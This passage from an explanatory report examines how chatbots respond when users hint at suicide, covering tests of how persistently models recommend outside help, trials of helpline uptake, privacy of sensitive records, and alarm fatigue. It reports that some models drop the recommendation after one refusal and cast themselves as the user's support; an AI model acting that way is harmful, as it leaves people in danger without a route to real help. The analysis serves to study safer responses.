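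The scripted user then declined the help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first refusal. But the Claude models asked about safety in almost every reply during this phase, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

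Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. Their scripted user had no personality and never softened, and the models had no system prompt, so a pizza assistant might behave differently. Still, a business shouldn't assume that a new version of a model will follow up better, because the newer version persisted less in all five pairs they compared.

### Whether people use a helpline they are offered

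Insel objects that there is little evidence that displaying a crisis line's number works. Google has shown helpline numbers above suicide-related searches for years, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether this changes how many people call.

There is better evidence for crisis lines themselves, though getting people to contact them is the weak point. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call.

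In Koko's trial, every flagged user saw a list of crisis services. Half of them, chosen at random, also had to say how likely they were to use it, and only 22% said "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could pick from a menu of reasons for holding back and read a short reply to each. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%) and that they didn't want anyone to call the police (43%).

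Among people who answered the follow-up, 48.9% of those who got this extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. Most people didn't answer, and if none of those people used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. Nobody checked whether the reported contacts took place, and one of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

A Dutch trial found no such effect. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of making contact. The visitors chose their main reason for not getting in touch, most often that their problems weren't serious enough, and then read either a message tailored to that reason or a general one. At the end they could press "exit" or "helpline". Of those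 who read the tailored message, 33.1% pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to get in touch later.

Both percentages are much higher than usual. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test go on to the contact page. The trial's participants were volunteers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a simple choice between two buttons, which a shop can easily copy, may matter more than persuasive wording.

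If a third of customers who admitted danger also pressed the button, only about 20 of the 100 people in danger per million conversations would reach the crisis line's page. So *b* for offering a helpline could be well below 1,000. But even if *b* were 200, the threshold for offering the helpline would be 20 / 220, or 9%, still far below the 26% after a "not OK". Weak evidence on helpline uptake is a better reason to ask about obstacles to calling and keep the chat open than to withhold the number.

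### What the business learns about its customers

A check-in question can produce a more sensitive record than the joke did. A shop that had only an odd remark about supper may now hold a named customer's statement that they are suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that AI systems generally lack the protections that American law gives to medical records.

Stronger responses intrude more on the customer's privacy. The program can ask a question or show a local helpline without knowing the customer's name. Koko asked about suicide plans without knowing its users' names, ages or locations, and the Dutch trial didn't store IP addresses. A handover lets an employee read the conversation, and only an emergency call requires the customer's address. The business can therefore withhold the address until a person has decided to call for help.

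In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, in order to protect users' privacy. Its Trusted Contact alerts give the general reason for concern but no chat transcript, though the company's reviewers examine the case first. Such limits may also make it easier for the many people who fear a police visit to answer honestly.

### Too many alarms for staff and customers

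If staff had to review all 8,500 flags per million conversations, they would find 84 false alarms for every real case and soon stop reading carefully. Ash's clinicians couldn't keep up even though a far larger share of their flags were correct.

The check-in question greatly reduces this burden. If only customers who say they aren't OK reach a person, staff see 228 cases per million conversations, about a quarter of them real. The shop with 200 chats a day would see around 17 cases a year. But the 40 people in danger who say they are fine would never reach staff.

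Customers can tire of alarms too. Most would rarely see a check-in question, since only about one conversation in 118 would include one, but someone who makes the same gloomy joke every Friday would get the question each week. If the shop remembered that this customer always jokes about death and stopped asking, it would hold a lasting record of their remarks and make the same mistake as the friends who got used to someone's morbid humour. A safer compromise is to vary the wording and ask at most once per order.
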